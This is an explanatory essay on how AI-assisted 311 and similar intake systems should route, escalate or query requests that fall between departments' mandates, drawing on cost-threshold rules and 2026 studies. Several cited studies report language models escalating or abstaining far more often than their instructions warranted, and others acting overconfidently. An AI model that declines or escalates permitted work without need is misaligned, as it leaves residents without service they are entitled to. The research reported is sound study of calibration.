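# How AI intake systems should handle requests that fall between institutional mandates

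## How a request ends up with no clear owner

An intake system is the people and software that receive a request, record it and decide where it goes. In many North American cities, the intake system for everyday public services is 311, a non-emergency phone number and app that serves many separate institutions. New York's 311 took about 36.5 million contacts in 2025 and connects people with more than 200 agencies and nonprofits (City of New York, 2026). Each institution has a mandate, meaning the matters it has the authority and duty to handle. The owner of a request is the department or person responsible for bringing it to an outcome. Routing means assigning the request to a department or team, ideally the owner. Cities, health services and companies increasingly let AI do part of this work. Pothole reports are easy to route because everyone agrees who fills potholes, but requests with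 no clear owner are harder to route.

*The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a request with no clear owner in New York. Shortly after midnight, a sulphurous smell filled an eight-unit apartment building and woke everyone. The fire department found no gas leak, told the residents the cause was a sewer backup, and left. Nobody in the hallway knew whose job it was to get rid of the smell. One neighbour called the management company. Donnelly opened the 311 app, which led straight to an AI-enabled "Smart Search" bar, typed "sewer backup", and did not get the right answer.

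Two things went wrong that night. The first was that the search missed NYC311's "Sewer Backup" category, although Donnelly had typed that exact name. The web portal lists that category for property owners and has another called "Sewage Leak or Odor Indoors". Better software can probably fix the search. The second was that the residents did not know who had to act, and a better search would not have told them. If the blockage was in the city's sewer, the Department of Environmental Protection had to clear it. If it was in the private line that joins the building to the sewer, the property owner had to, as the City of New York's *A Plan to Prevent Confirmed Sewer Backups* (2019) sets out. In either case, the landlord may be responsible for the flat itself. Brick Underground's *Is my landlord responsible for cleaning up a storm-related sewer backup?* explains that New York landlords must make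 an apartment livable again after a storm-related backup, whatever the city does about the pipe.

### From report to assignment

Intake has five steps: receive the request, record it, judge how urgent it is, assign it, and confirm to the person what happened. The City of New York's sewer plan shows how these steps work for a sewer backup. Anyone can report a backup by phone or online, and a 311 operator or the web form records the details. The city's maintenance software turns the report into a service request and routes it to the right one of seven maintenance yards. A crew then checks the nearest manholes upstream and downstream. Afterwards, the crew tries to tell the person who complained whether the problem is resolved, needs more work, or is in the owner's own line. If nobody is home, the crew leaves a tag on the door.

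Intake there rarely includes a separate step for judging urgency, because the category already determines it. The New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *State of the Sewers 2025* (2025) gives a target of 7 hours for resolving a sewer backup complaint and 8 days for a complaint about a catch basin, the drain that takes rainwater off the street. Someone who picks the wrong category therefore also gets the wrong target time.

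Software can assign requests in three different ways. The oldest uses a fixed table that lists a department for each category. A caller or operator picks the category, and the software looks up the department. This method is predictable and easy to check, but it is only as good as the table, and a request that fits no category is not assigned to any department.

A text classifier matches a person's own words to the nearest category on a list. CivicPlus' *January 13, 2026 SeeClickFix 311 CRM Release Notes* (2026) describe this kind of search in software for local governments. It compares the meaning of a typed term with each category's name and any keywords the city has attached, so it can find a category whose title shares no word with the search. New York's "Smart Select", which the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists among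 the city's AI tools, suggests request types from a photo of the problem; the user chooses one and goes on to a pre-filled form or a help article. These tools spare people from learning the city's vocabulary, but they can only suggest categories already on the list. Ranking by closeness always produces a top result, even when no category fits, unless the designers set a cutoff below which the tool returns nothing.

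The newest arrangement is a language-model agent, a program that can talk with the person making the request and write to the ticketing system, where it might open a request, fill in the department or close the case. It can ask for missing facts or notice that one complaint contains two problems. It can also assign a request to a department whose mandate doesn't cover it, and that entry will look the same as a correct one.

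### AI in 311 services in 2026

Judging by published accounts, most of the AI in 311 services during 2026 helped people find a category or answered their questions, while the underlying table still determined the assignment. New York first used Smart Select in December 2025. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation counted 86 algorithmic tools at 19 agencies for that year, up from 55 the year before, though critics consider the list imperfect, according to City & State New York's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). In March 2025, the city's technology chief promised the council AI chat assistants for 311 that would understand context and reduce repeated typing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Upcoming AI enhancements for 311 system* (2025). In February 2026, however, the city shut down its MyCity chatbot, which had answered questions using 311 help articles and other material.

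CivicPlus' *February 13, 2026 SeeClickFix 311 CRM Release Notes* (2026) describe a new setting that lets each local government control both the AI category search and a photo tool. The City of Toronto's *311 Toronto* page offers an AI assistant in beta and directs people to live staff for personal matters. In *More than 2,000 calls a day*, Medel (2026) describes San Antonio's 311 as the city's "nonemergency front door". KSAT (2026) found on a visit that the call centre has staff seven days a week to route requests to the appropriate department.

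Callers to the 311 line in Riverside, California can press 1 for a city employee or 2 for Rivy, an AI assistant that answers questions and lets them submit and track service requests. TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that Rivy had handled 8,919 calls, compared with about 129,000 answered by city operators, and that about a quarter of Rivy's calls were transferred to a live operator. When asked how accurate Rivy was, a city official cited the three quarters of calls that weren't transferred. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a caller can hang up satisfied with a wrong answer. The official also said Riverside lets callers choose because other public agencies had drawn complaints after making AI the only option.

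Police and emergency centres are also adopting AI for their non-emergency lines. Santa Maria, California announced its plan in August, and its police chief conceded that the technology could make errors (Hanna, 2026, *Santa Maria police will use AI for non-emergency calls*). Colorado Springs launched an agent in September (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). The centre that serves Salt Lake County takes about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, roughly 70% of them routine questions such as office hours, and it scheduled its own agent for December 4 (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). Requests like Donnelly's are harder to handle than routine questions, for reasons that vary from case to case.

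### Four kinds of gap

Often the mandates are clear, but the facts needed to apply them are missing. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the New York City Department of Environmental Protection received an average of 11,775 sewer backup complaints a year and confirmed 2,638 of them, about 22%, as problems in its own sewers. In the other cases, the cause was inside the building or in its private sewer connection, or the crew found no problem. Crews judge by the water level in the sewer when they arrive, so a backup that had already drained would presumably go unconfirmed, and the city's true share may be somewhat higher. However well a classifier handles language, it can't determine who is responsible from the words "sewer backup", because someone has to inspect the sewer first.

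Such a request therefore needs someone to find out where the fault is. New York makes one department responsible for the inspection, whoever turns out to be responsible for the repair. Greater Sudbury, Ontario, goes further, according to the city's *What To Do If You Have a Sewer Backup*. A resident who calls 311 gets a contractor who clears the blockage and films the pipe, and the city then decides who was responsible and who pays the invoice. Oklahoma City can't always repair first and settle the bill later, because state law forbids its utilities department to spend ratepayers' money on repairs to private property, according to the city's *Sewer Backups*. A crew that traces the fault to a private line therefore has to stop there.

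In other cases everyone has the facts, but two mandates overlap. Suppose tree roots have grown into a city sewer through a crack. The Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) removes the roots and repairs the pipe. If the tree stands on the public right of way, it belongs to the Parks Department, which decides whether to remove it. The City of New York's plan sensibly lets DEP refer root problems to Parks, but both departments still have a claim to the resident's blocked drain. Asking the resident more questions won't settle who is responsible. The system has to split the request between the departments, or somebody has to name a lead. Otherwise, each department can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it.

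Other requests fall under no mandate. NYC311 tells the public that the city does not accept complaints about body or cooking odours from a residence. It takes complaints about bright lights from a parking lot, but not from a home. So a person kept awake by a smell may be entitled to a sewer crew within seven hours if the source is a drain, but to no help from the city if it is a neighbour's cooking. No department handles cooking odours, so routing the complaint to one only delays the refusal. The person needs a refusal and the reason for it, and perhaps a pointer to someone outside the city government, such as the landlord.

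The remaining gap is harder to see from outside. An owner exists on paper, but the intake system has no record of it, or the owner does not act. *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (Tang, 2026) describes how Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, encountered the first problem in September 2026 when calling New York's 311 with a question about an application for IDNYC, the city's identity card. The representative was helpful and quickly found a Mandarin interpreter. But 311 had no service-request category for IDNYC, so it could not open a case number. It could only forward the question as programme feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days. Tang points out that somebody in the city government had the answer all along, but there was no way to reach that person.

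Institutional records can have basic gaps. In September 2025 the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to help draft a standard list of the city's agencies and governance organisations. The inputs included the citywide organisation chart and separate lists from three other offices, and staff reviewed the result before publication. A list of which bodies exist is useful, but it does not show what each one must do.

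To the person waiting, a request whose owner fails to act can look the same as one whose owner is undocumented, but the two problems need different remedies. Brownstoner's *Sewage Floods Flatbush Basement While Homeowner Awaits Fix From City* describes a Brooklyn man who was calling 311 twice a day to have the sewer pumped. Department workers had told him that pumping was a stopgap and that the line needed a lasting repair, which he said the department was slow to make. His calls were all going to the right place. A bill introduced by a New York council member in April 2026 would at least require 311 to state when an agency is unable to act on a request (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 852*, 2026). When the owner is undocumented, the remedy is to find it and record its duty so that the next request can be routed there. When a known owner does not act, sending the request again changes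 little, and someone with authority over the department has to step in.

All four gaps may look the same in a classifier's scores. Either no category scores well or two score about equally, though sometimes one scores very well and is wrong, as "sewer backup" would be for a blocked private line. A low score is a reason to pause and review the request, but it does not show whether the request needs an inspection, a lead department, a refusal or a supervisor.

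### Urgency is a separate question

Triage means judging how urgent a request is, and a system can do that well even if it has no information about who owns the request. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation uses the term similarly in its guide for agencies, where triage systems assess incoming cases "to determine their importance" and set priorities for follow-up. The office classifies Smart Select, which sorts photos into categories, as information presentation rather than triage.

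A request's urgency and its ownership can vary independently. A backed-up sewer and a clogged catch basin have the same owner, but their targets are 7 hours and 8 days. Sewage coming up through a basement floor is equally foul whether the blockage is on the city's side or the landlord's. On the night Donnelly describes, the fire department settled the most pressing question, whether the building was about to explode, but not who owned the problem.

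Keeping the question of urgency separate from the question of ownership matters most when a request sounds urgent and it is unclear who should handle it. The Salt Lake centre's design at least allows for this. Its director told KSL that the agent is "set very sensitive" and immediately passes a caller who describes any kind of emergency to a live dispatcher. That rule doesn't require the agent to work out first whether the matter belongs to the police, the fire service or an ambulance crew.

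### What the system can do

When a request arrives without a plain owner, an intake system has five options.

- Guess: assign the request to the likeliest owner and move on.
- Ask: put a question to the person who made the request, and assign it after the answer.
- Escalate: pass the decision to a human with the authority to make it.
- Hold: keep the request open and unassigned until some fact arrives or a set time runs out.
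- Refuse with reasons: tell the person that the institution will not take the matter on, and why.

Asking, escalating and holding all involve abstention, which here means not naming an owner because the available information does not settle who it is. Guessing means naming one anyway, at the risk of misrouting the request, or assigning it to a department that does not own it. In practice, a system would often use several options in sequence. For example, it might ask one question, get no reply, hold the request for an hour and then escalate it. Of the five options, holding needs the most monitoring. If nobody is responsible for returning to a held request, it can become a silent drop, a request that ends with no outcome, refusal or new owner, and without any notice to the person who made it.

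## When to route on a guess and when to escalate

When an intake system has identified the likeliest owner of a request but isn't certain, it can send the request there anyway or pass the decision to a person. Asking the resident a question is sometimes better than either. Which of the first two options is better depends on three numbers: the chance p that the guess is right, the loss c_w from a misrouting, and the loss c_l from having a person decide.

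A correct guess costs nothing extra and a wrong one costs c_w, so routing on the guess has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. If the human always gets it right, escalating costs c_l and no more. Escalation is therefore cheaper whenever c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w. Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate when p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a misrouting wastes 40 minutes of crew and clerk time, counting the crew's needless trip and the clerk's work sending the request on, and a human check takes 5, the system should route on a guess only when its confidence is above 1 − 5/40, or 0.875. At a confidence of 0.80, guessing wastes an expected 0.20 × 40 = 8 minutes, more than the check takes, so the system should escalate. At 0.95, the expected waste is only 2 minutes, so the system should route without a check. These figures are invented, but an eightfold gap between the two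 times is plausible, and it already makes "probably right" too weak a reason to route.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Recent proposals for scoring language models also use it. In the scheme that *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. At t = 0.875, a wrong answer loses 7 points. This is the same 7-to-1 ratio as in the example, where a wrong guess wastes 35 minutes compared with escalating and a right one saves 5.

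In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the rule to agents built on language models and prove two theorems about it. The first is that, if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. A higher threshold leads to checks that are not worth making, and a lower one leads to errors that a check would have prevented.

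The second theorem covers an agent that reports confidence p + μ, for some constant μ, when its real chance of being right is p. It behaves as if its threshold were μ lower than the one its designers set, and its expected loss rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. If the system in the example is overconfident by 15 points, it will route a request that it has a 0.75 chance of getting right, because it reports 0.90. That guess loses an expected 10 minutes, while a check would take 5. If the system is underconfident by 15 points, it never reports more than 0.85 and escalates everything, including the requests it is certain to get right.

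### A human who can also be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the human always routes correctly. If the human is right only 90% of the time, escalating takes the 5-minute check plus a 10% risk of a 40-minute misrouting, or 9 minutes on average. Routing on a guess at 0.80 confidence still has an expected delay of 8 minutes, so guessing is now faster. The confidence needed to justify a guess falls from 0.875 to 0.775.

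Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this version of the rule in a model called Bayesian self-escalation. A "junior" language model works on a task, updates its estimated probability of success with each piece of text it generates, and can hand the task over at any point to a "senior" that is right with probability q. At the last step, the earlier rule applies with q in place of 1, so the junior should escalate if its estimate is below q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of a wrong answer.

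Before the last step, continuing uses resources, which favours handing over now, but it also brings evidence, which favours waiting. In Shaikh's simulation, where each step carried a very small penalty, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task and jumped to 0.75 only at the end. Similarly, a confidence of 0.5 after a caller's first sentence is no reason for an intake agent to escalate if the second sentence will probably settle the matter.

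Equivalently, the system should escalate only if the human's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than c_l/c_w, which is 12.5 percentage points in the example. The comparison has to concern the request at hand, since a reviewer who is excellent on average may do no better than the software on the cases that the software finds hard. Shaikh ran a small test with two code-writing models on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the smaller one had failed, or 56%. Because the larger model took the place of a human reviewer, the 56% figure does not carry over to a 311 office. Human reviewers probably also do worse on the requests that the software finds hard, because some requests are hard for everyone.

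For example, escalating one of the sewer backups described earlier to a reviewer at a desk helps very little, even if the reviewer is skilled and the software's confidence is low, because the reviewer can't see into the pipe either. Escalation helps far more when the reviewer has the authority to name a lead or knows something the system has no record of, such as an informal agreement between two departments about tree roots.

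### What language models do when left to choose

A designer could leave the decision to a language model and hope it escalates at about the right point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on decisions people had made: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth set, of ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars, as a side check.

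Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In most runs the prompt included a hint with a success rate, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. By comparing hints with different rates, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model went from mostly escalating to mostly acting, which they called its implicit threshold.

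The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the line fitted to the model's choices predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor maker predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. The prompts in these runs didn't specify how bad a wrong guess was relative to an escalation, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a city that needs a threshold of 87.5% and installs one of these models without checking its threshold could get an agent that guesses on nearly every request or one that sends most requests to staff.

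The researchers also removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate alone. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. The second theorem assumes a constant bias, which a designer could cancel by moving the threshold. GPT-5-mini's bias varied by condition, so an intake system with that profile would need a separate correction for each category of request.

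DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to align the models' decisions with a stated penalty by telling them that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating. Under that ratio, a model should act only when its chance of being right is at least 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this standard.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
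| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B made almost no use of the cost information unless it could also reason. Extra reasoning alone did not help either, because the model escalated less even though its predictions improved. The samples were small, with only 50 scenarios per condition in the reasoning runs, but the gain from combining cost information with reasoning was large for both models.

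Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy off the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The trained model made the lower-cost choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the hint, the model did the same arithmetic with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the fourfold cost ratio, it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. Fine-tuning had taught it the rule but could not supply the accuracy figure, and a resident's complaint seldom comes with one. The tasks were also all choices between two answers, whereas an intake system may have dozens of departments to consider, and sometimes none of them is responsible.

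Later tests give little reason to think that the problem goes away as models improve. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 15,000 questions. Half were answerable. The rest had missing information or contradictory premises, and the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. The scoring deducted more points for errors on questions with more serious consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined or asked for clarification on only 62% of the questions that called for it, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest overall score, although it answered just 62% of the answerable questions correctly. *UtilityBench* also tested four of the models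 with reasoning switched on, and in all four, accuracy rose and appropriate refusals fell.

Telling a model about the penalty may not help much either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, gain 1 point for a right answer, and score 0 for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly everything. Models can also abstain too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items although its instructions set the bar for answering at 10% confidence.

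As a simple remedy, Wang, Zhou and colleagues also applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence in ordinary code outside the model. This raised the scores of all ten models they list on the hardest set of questions. It is a sensible design for an intake system too, since staff can inspect and change a line of code. But under the heavy penalties, all ten models still scored below the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was too high, even though the threshold was right.

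### Where the confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get p from a language model is to ask for it, but there is reason to be wary of the number it gives. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then either kept the answer or switched to "I don't know". The ratings predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct.

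Kumaran measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. The models' internal probabilities for the answer options did better, scoring between 0.62 and 0.80. A system that can read those probabilities should use them over stated confidence, but many commercial models do not expose them.

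The most direct evidence on routing comes from Gupta (2026), *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. Gupta applied the rule to a public set of 47,837 IT help desk requests, sorted into eight queues. The penalty was 0 for a correct route, 1 for a human check and 5 for a wrong route, which gives a theoretical confidence threshold of 0.80. A simple statistical classifier, trained on about 33,500 past tickets, sent 15.3% of the test tickets to the wrong queue when it routed everything. With a threshold, wrong routes fell to 3.5% and the average penalty per ticket fell by 38%. These figures imply that roughly three tickets in ten went to a person.

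Gupta tried several thresholds for that classifier on a separate batch of tickets with known answers, and 0.60 worked best, not the 0.80 given by the formula. The classifier was probably underconfident, so a reported 0.60 meant a considerably higher chance of being right. An organisation that had used 0.80 would have made many needless checks, as the second theorem predicts.

The best language model in Gupta's test put 48% of tickets in the right queue, against 88% for the best trained classifier on the same tickets. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, reported a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket and was right on 46%. Gupta used past results to correct that score to 0.48, but it was still the same for every ticket, so it could not separate good guesses from bad ones. After such corrections, seven of the eight language-model set-ups sent every ticket to a human at the 0.80 threshold, and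 the eighth routed 19 in 1,000 automatically.

The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. They were small or fairly old, and they were given only the queue names and at most 24 examples, with no definitions, while the classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of tickets. Names like "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" mean little to an outsider. Still, a city does much the same thing when it gives a general-purpose model its category list and a short prompt. If it has years of closed requests, it can do better by checking how often similar requests ended up with the department the system proposes.

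### When more escalation means a longer queue

The rule treats c_l as fixed, but it rises with the number of escalations if the same few people handle them all. Suppose one reviewer does all the checks, which average 5 minutes but vary in length, and requests arrive at random. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before a check begins is 5 minutes at six requests an hour, 25 minutes at ten, and 55 minutes at eleven. At twelve, the reviewer has no slack and the backlog grows without limit.

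If the city values a minute of the resident's waiting as much as a minute of staff time, an escalation at ten requests an hour counts as 30 minutes instead of 5. The confidence threshold for guessing drops from 0.875 to 0.25, and the guess at 0.80 confidence, which counts as 8 minutes, becomes much better than escalating. The 30 minutes is still an underestimate, because each escalated request also delays the ones behind it.

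*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the formula by setting the threshold at 1 − M(b)/c_e, where c_e is the cost of an error, b is the number of requests already waiting, and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more, including the later delays it causes. As the backlog grows, M(b) rises and the system should escalate less. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model, but adds that no threshold will keep both errors and the queue under control if requests too risky to automate arrive faster than staff can review them. The organisation then has to hire reviewers or accept fewer requests.

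The escalation rule should therefore take staffing into account. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, makes the same point and adds that an escalation is useless if the human gets to it only after the action can no longer be undone. It recommends treating the action as denied when no one is available in time. That may suit an agent about to make a payment, but in public intake it would leave a resident without service because the reviewers were busy. An intake system needs a different fallback.

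Lowering the threshold for escalation when staff are busy postpones some of their work instead of removing it. In a 311 service, a misrouted request often comes back, either from the department that rejected it or from the resident who calls again, and it may land with the same reviewers. The models of Saketos and colleagues and of Wang and Rachev apply a one-time penalty for each automated error, so the queueing formulas will overstate the relief. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this kind of rework and finds that AI can cut the average human time per task and still lengthen the waits. AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its work and repairing its errors takes less human time than doing the job by hand.

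### How cautious to be

Much of the disagreement over how readily a system should escalate is about what to include in c_w. Help desks have decent figures for the cost of a human contact, and Gupta cites a North American average of $17.19 for an IT ticket taken by phone. Misroutings are harder to price, and Gupta's ratio of five to one is an assumption. A department that counts only its own staff time will set c_w too low, because most of the harm falls on the resident. In New York, for instance, a sewer backup filed under the wrong category can get a target of days instead of hours. If c_w in the example is two hours instead of 40 minutes, the threshold rises from 0.875 to about 0.96. Because c_w also varies by request, most of all in emergencies, a single threshold for the whole service is hard to defend.

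A second reason for caution is that escalation helps the organisation learn from its mistakes. Saketos and colleagues study a setting in which the system finds out whether its answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the system overestimates its accuracy early on, it stops escalating and never receives the evidence that would correct it. Their remedy is to use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in, which means escalating more at first and less later. An intake system can get some feedback without expert review, because a department may return a request that isn't its own. But the department may also just close the request, which then looks like a success in the record. Reviewing a random sample of confidently routed requests would catch some of these errors. Wang and Rachev similarly recommend escalating more when the software becomes less reliable,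 provided the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion. A reorganisation of city departments would be an obvious time to do this.

Human help can also lose value if it comes late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and they took over when it failed. When the monitoring software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent, the human takeover preserved service quality. When it escalated because the customer was already frustrated, the takeover worked less well, and the workers put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Takeovers that workers initiated themselves, often before the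 customer became frustrated, limited the damage. In the rule's terms, q falls as a conversation goes wrong, so a system that waits for complaints before escalating gets less from its 5 minutes.

However, many offers of escalation seem unnecessary. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a redesigned customer assistant on about 2,700 users. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, and the share that routed the user to one on request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%, so those who needed a person apparently still got one. This also means the change saved staff little work. The test is therefore better evidence that an assistant can stop offering help nobody takes up than that it can safely operate with fewer reviewers.

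A system can also err in both directions at once. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gave coding agents tasks with missing or contradictory information. Some agents acted confidently on wrong beliefs, while others sent broad, imprecise requests for help. Training that rewarded well-aimed requests improved both the agents' help-seeking and their success on the tasks. Adjusting a threshold cannot improve both, because it only trades one kind of error for the other.

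For a new intake system, the case for escalating uncertain requests is stronger than the case for guessing. Such systems are more often overconfident than underconfident, wrong guesses harm residents in ways the department doesn't record, and early reviews provide the data needed to set the escalation threshold. The case weakens as those data accumulate, and it was never strong for requests where the reviewer has no more information than the software. Escalating those takes up reviewers' time that other requests need.

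## When to ask the person a question first

Asking the person who made a request makes sense only when that person has the missing fact. Suppose a resident reports only "a sewer smell" in a city whose sewer department handles smells from street drains and whose housing inspectors handle smells indoors. The resident knows where the smell is, so it makes sense to ask. Asking wouldn't help in the earlier case of tree roots in a sewer pipe, because the resident can't resolve uncertainty about mandates.

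Other missing facts are in the institution's records. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from simulated shop and airline service tasks by where the missing information was. In 89.1% of steps it was in the company's systems or policies, and in the other 10.9% the customer had to provide it. One agent asked a customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another checked the available flights but didn't ask what the customer meant by a "later" flight, and booked the wrong one.

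To fix this, the researchers had a model propose several readings of what the customer wants and predict the next action under each. If the readings lead to different actions, the agent asks the customer. If the right action is unclear even within a single reading, it checks the records. This agent completed 28.2% of tasks on average, compared with 25.2% for a version that could only ask and 22.9% for one that could only check. All three used a small model and the test had just 165 tasks, so the exact gaps mean little. A 311 line probably also receives vaguer requests than an airline, which would raise the share that only the person can clarify.

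Atlanta's 311 chatbot confused residents by asking them about jurisdiction. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the chatbot through 144 survey comments and 16 interviews in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*. When someone reported a problem, it asked, "In which city?" All the interviewees were confused and typed "Atlanta", meaning the metropolitan area, which contains 140 municipalities, but the chatbot needed the municipality responsible for the place where the problem was. In 10 interviews and 8 survey comments, people described reports that failed because of the location. Residents can usually give an address or mark a place on a map, and software can then look up the municipality.

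### What a question costs

In the earlier example, misrouting delayed a request by 40 minutes and a human check took 5. Suppose a sewer smell has a 60% chance of belonging to the sewer department and a 40% chance of belonging to the housing inspectors. If the system guesses the sewer department, the expected delay is 0.40 × 40 = 16 minutes. Asking "Is the smell in the street or inside your building?" takes 2 minutes and raises the system's confidence to 95%, which brings the expected delay to 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 minutes. That is much shorter than the delay from guessing and slightly shorter than the human check.

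Some people will give up when questioned, however. If one in ten does, and each lost request costs 40 minutes, the total becomes:

2 + 0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 40 = 7.8 minutes

Asking is now worse than a perfect human check, but still better than a guess. More generally, if a share d of people give up, the average loss from asking is 4 + 38d minutes. Asking is better than guessing until almost a third of people give up, but better than the human check only if fewer than about one in 38 do.

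The one-in-ten figure is invented. The closest real data come from *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026), which analyses call-centre records covering about 4.5 million completed conversations with agents. Fewer than 3% of calls ended with the caller giving up. At 3%, the question would add 5.1 minutes, about the same as the check. But those callers were waiting for a person, and people may be quicker to leave a chatbot that keeps asking them things.

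Most of the 7.8 minutes comes from lost requests, and a designer can largely prevent these losses. The system can record the request before it asks anything, and send it to a reviewer if the person doesn't answer.

| Option | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Guess | 16 |
| Ask, and everyone answers | 4 |
| Ask, and lose the one in ten who give up | 7.8 |
| Ask, and send unanswered requests to a perfect reviewer | 4.3 |
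| Go straight to a perfect reviewer | 5 |
| Go straight to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 9 |

With that fallback, asking is again the best option, even though one person in ten still doesn't answer. The fallback works only if the first message contains enough to act on, such as a location or a phone number. If a form saves nothing until the person answers the last question, everyone who gives up partway is silently dropped. Urgent requests need a separate calculation, because the two-minute delay may itself do harm.

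### Which question, and when to stop

The calculation above is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a procedure for language models. The model lists candidate questions. For each one, it estimates how likely each answer is, works out the best action after each answer, and averages the results. The question's value is the improvement over the best action available now. The model subtracts a penalty for asking, picks the question with the highest net value, and stops when none has a value above zero after the penalty.

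For the sewer smell, the best option without a question is the human check, with an expected loss of 5 minutes compared with 16 for the guess. If everyone answers, the question reduces the expected time lost to misrouting to 2 minutes. It therefore saves 3 minutes and takes 2, for a net gain of 1. The system should then stop asking, because even a perfect second question could save only the remaining 2 minutes and would take another 2 to ask.

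A question can also be informative but have no value, because no answer would change what the system does. Suppose the system asks how long the smell has been there, and the answer moves the sewer department's probability from 60% to either 70% or 52%. Either way, the sewer department is still the most likely owner, and having a human check is still better than guessing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares value-of-information reasoning with other methods, including asking whatever reduces uncertainty most. In household tasks with simulated users, the assistant using value-of-information reasoning satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

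Their method also includes an easier alternative to asking, which is to act and let the person correct the result. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often skipped the question. In intake, this works if the correction comes early. Reading back "smell indoors, second floor" before filing the request lets a resident fix a mistake in seconds, and people often correct themselves without being asked. Once a crew has driven to the wrong place, most of the 40 minutes is gone.

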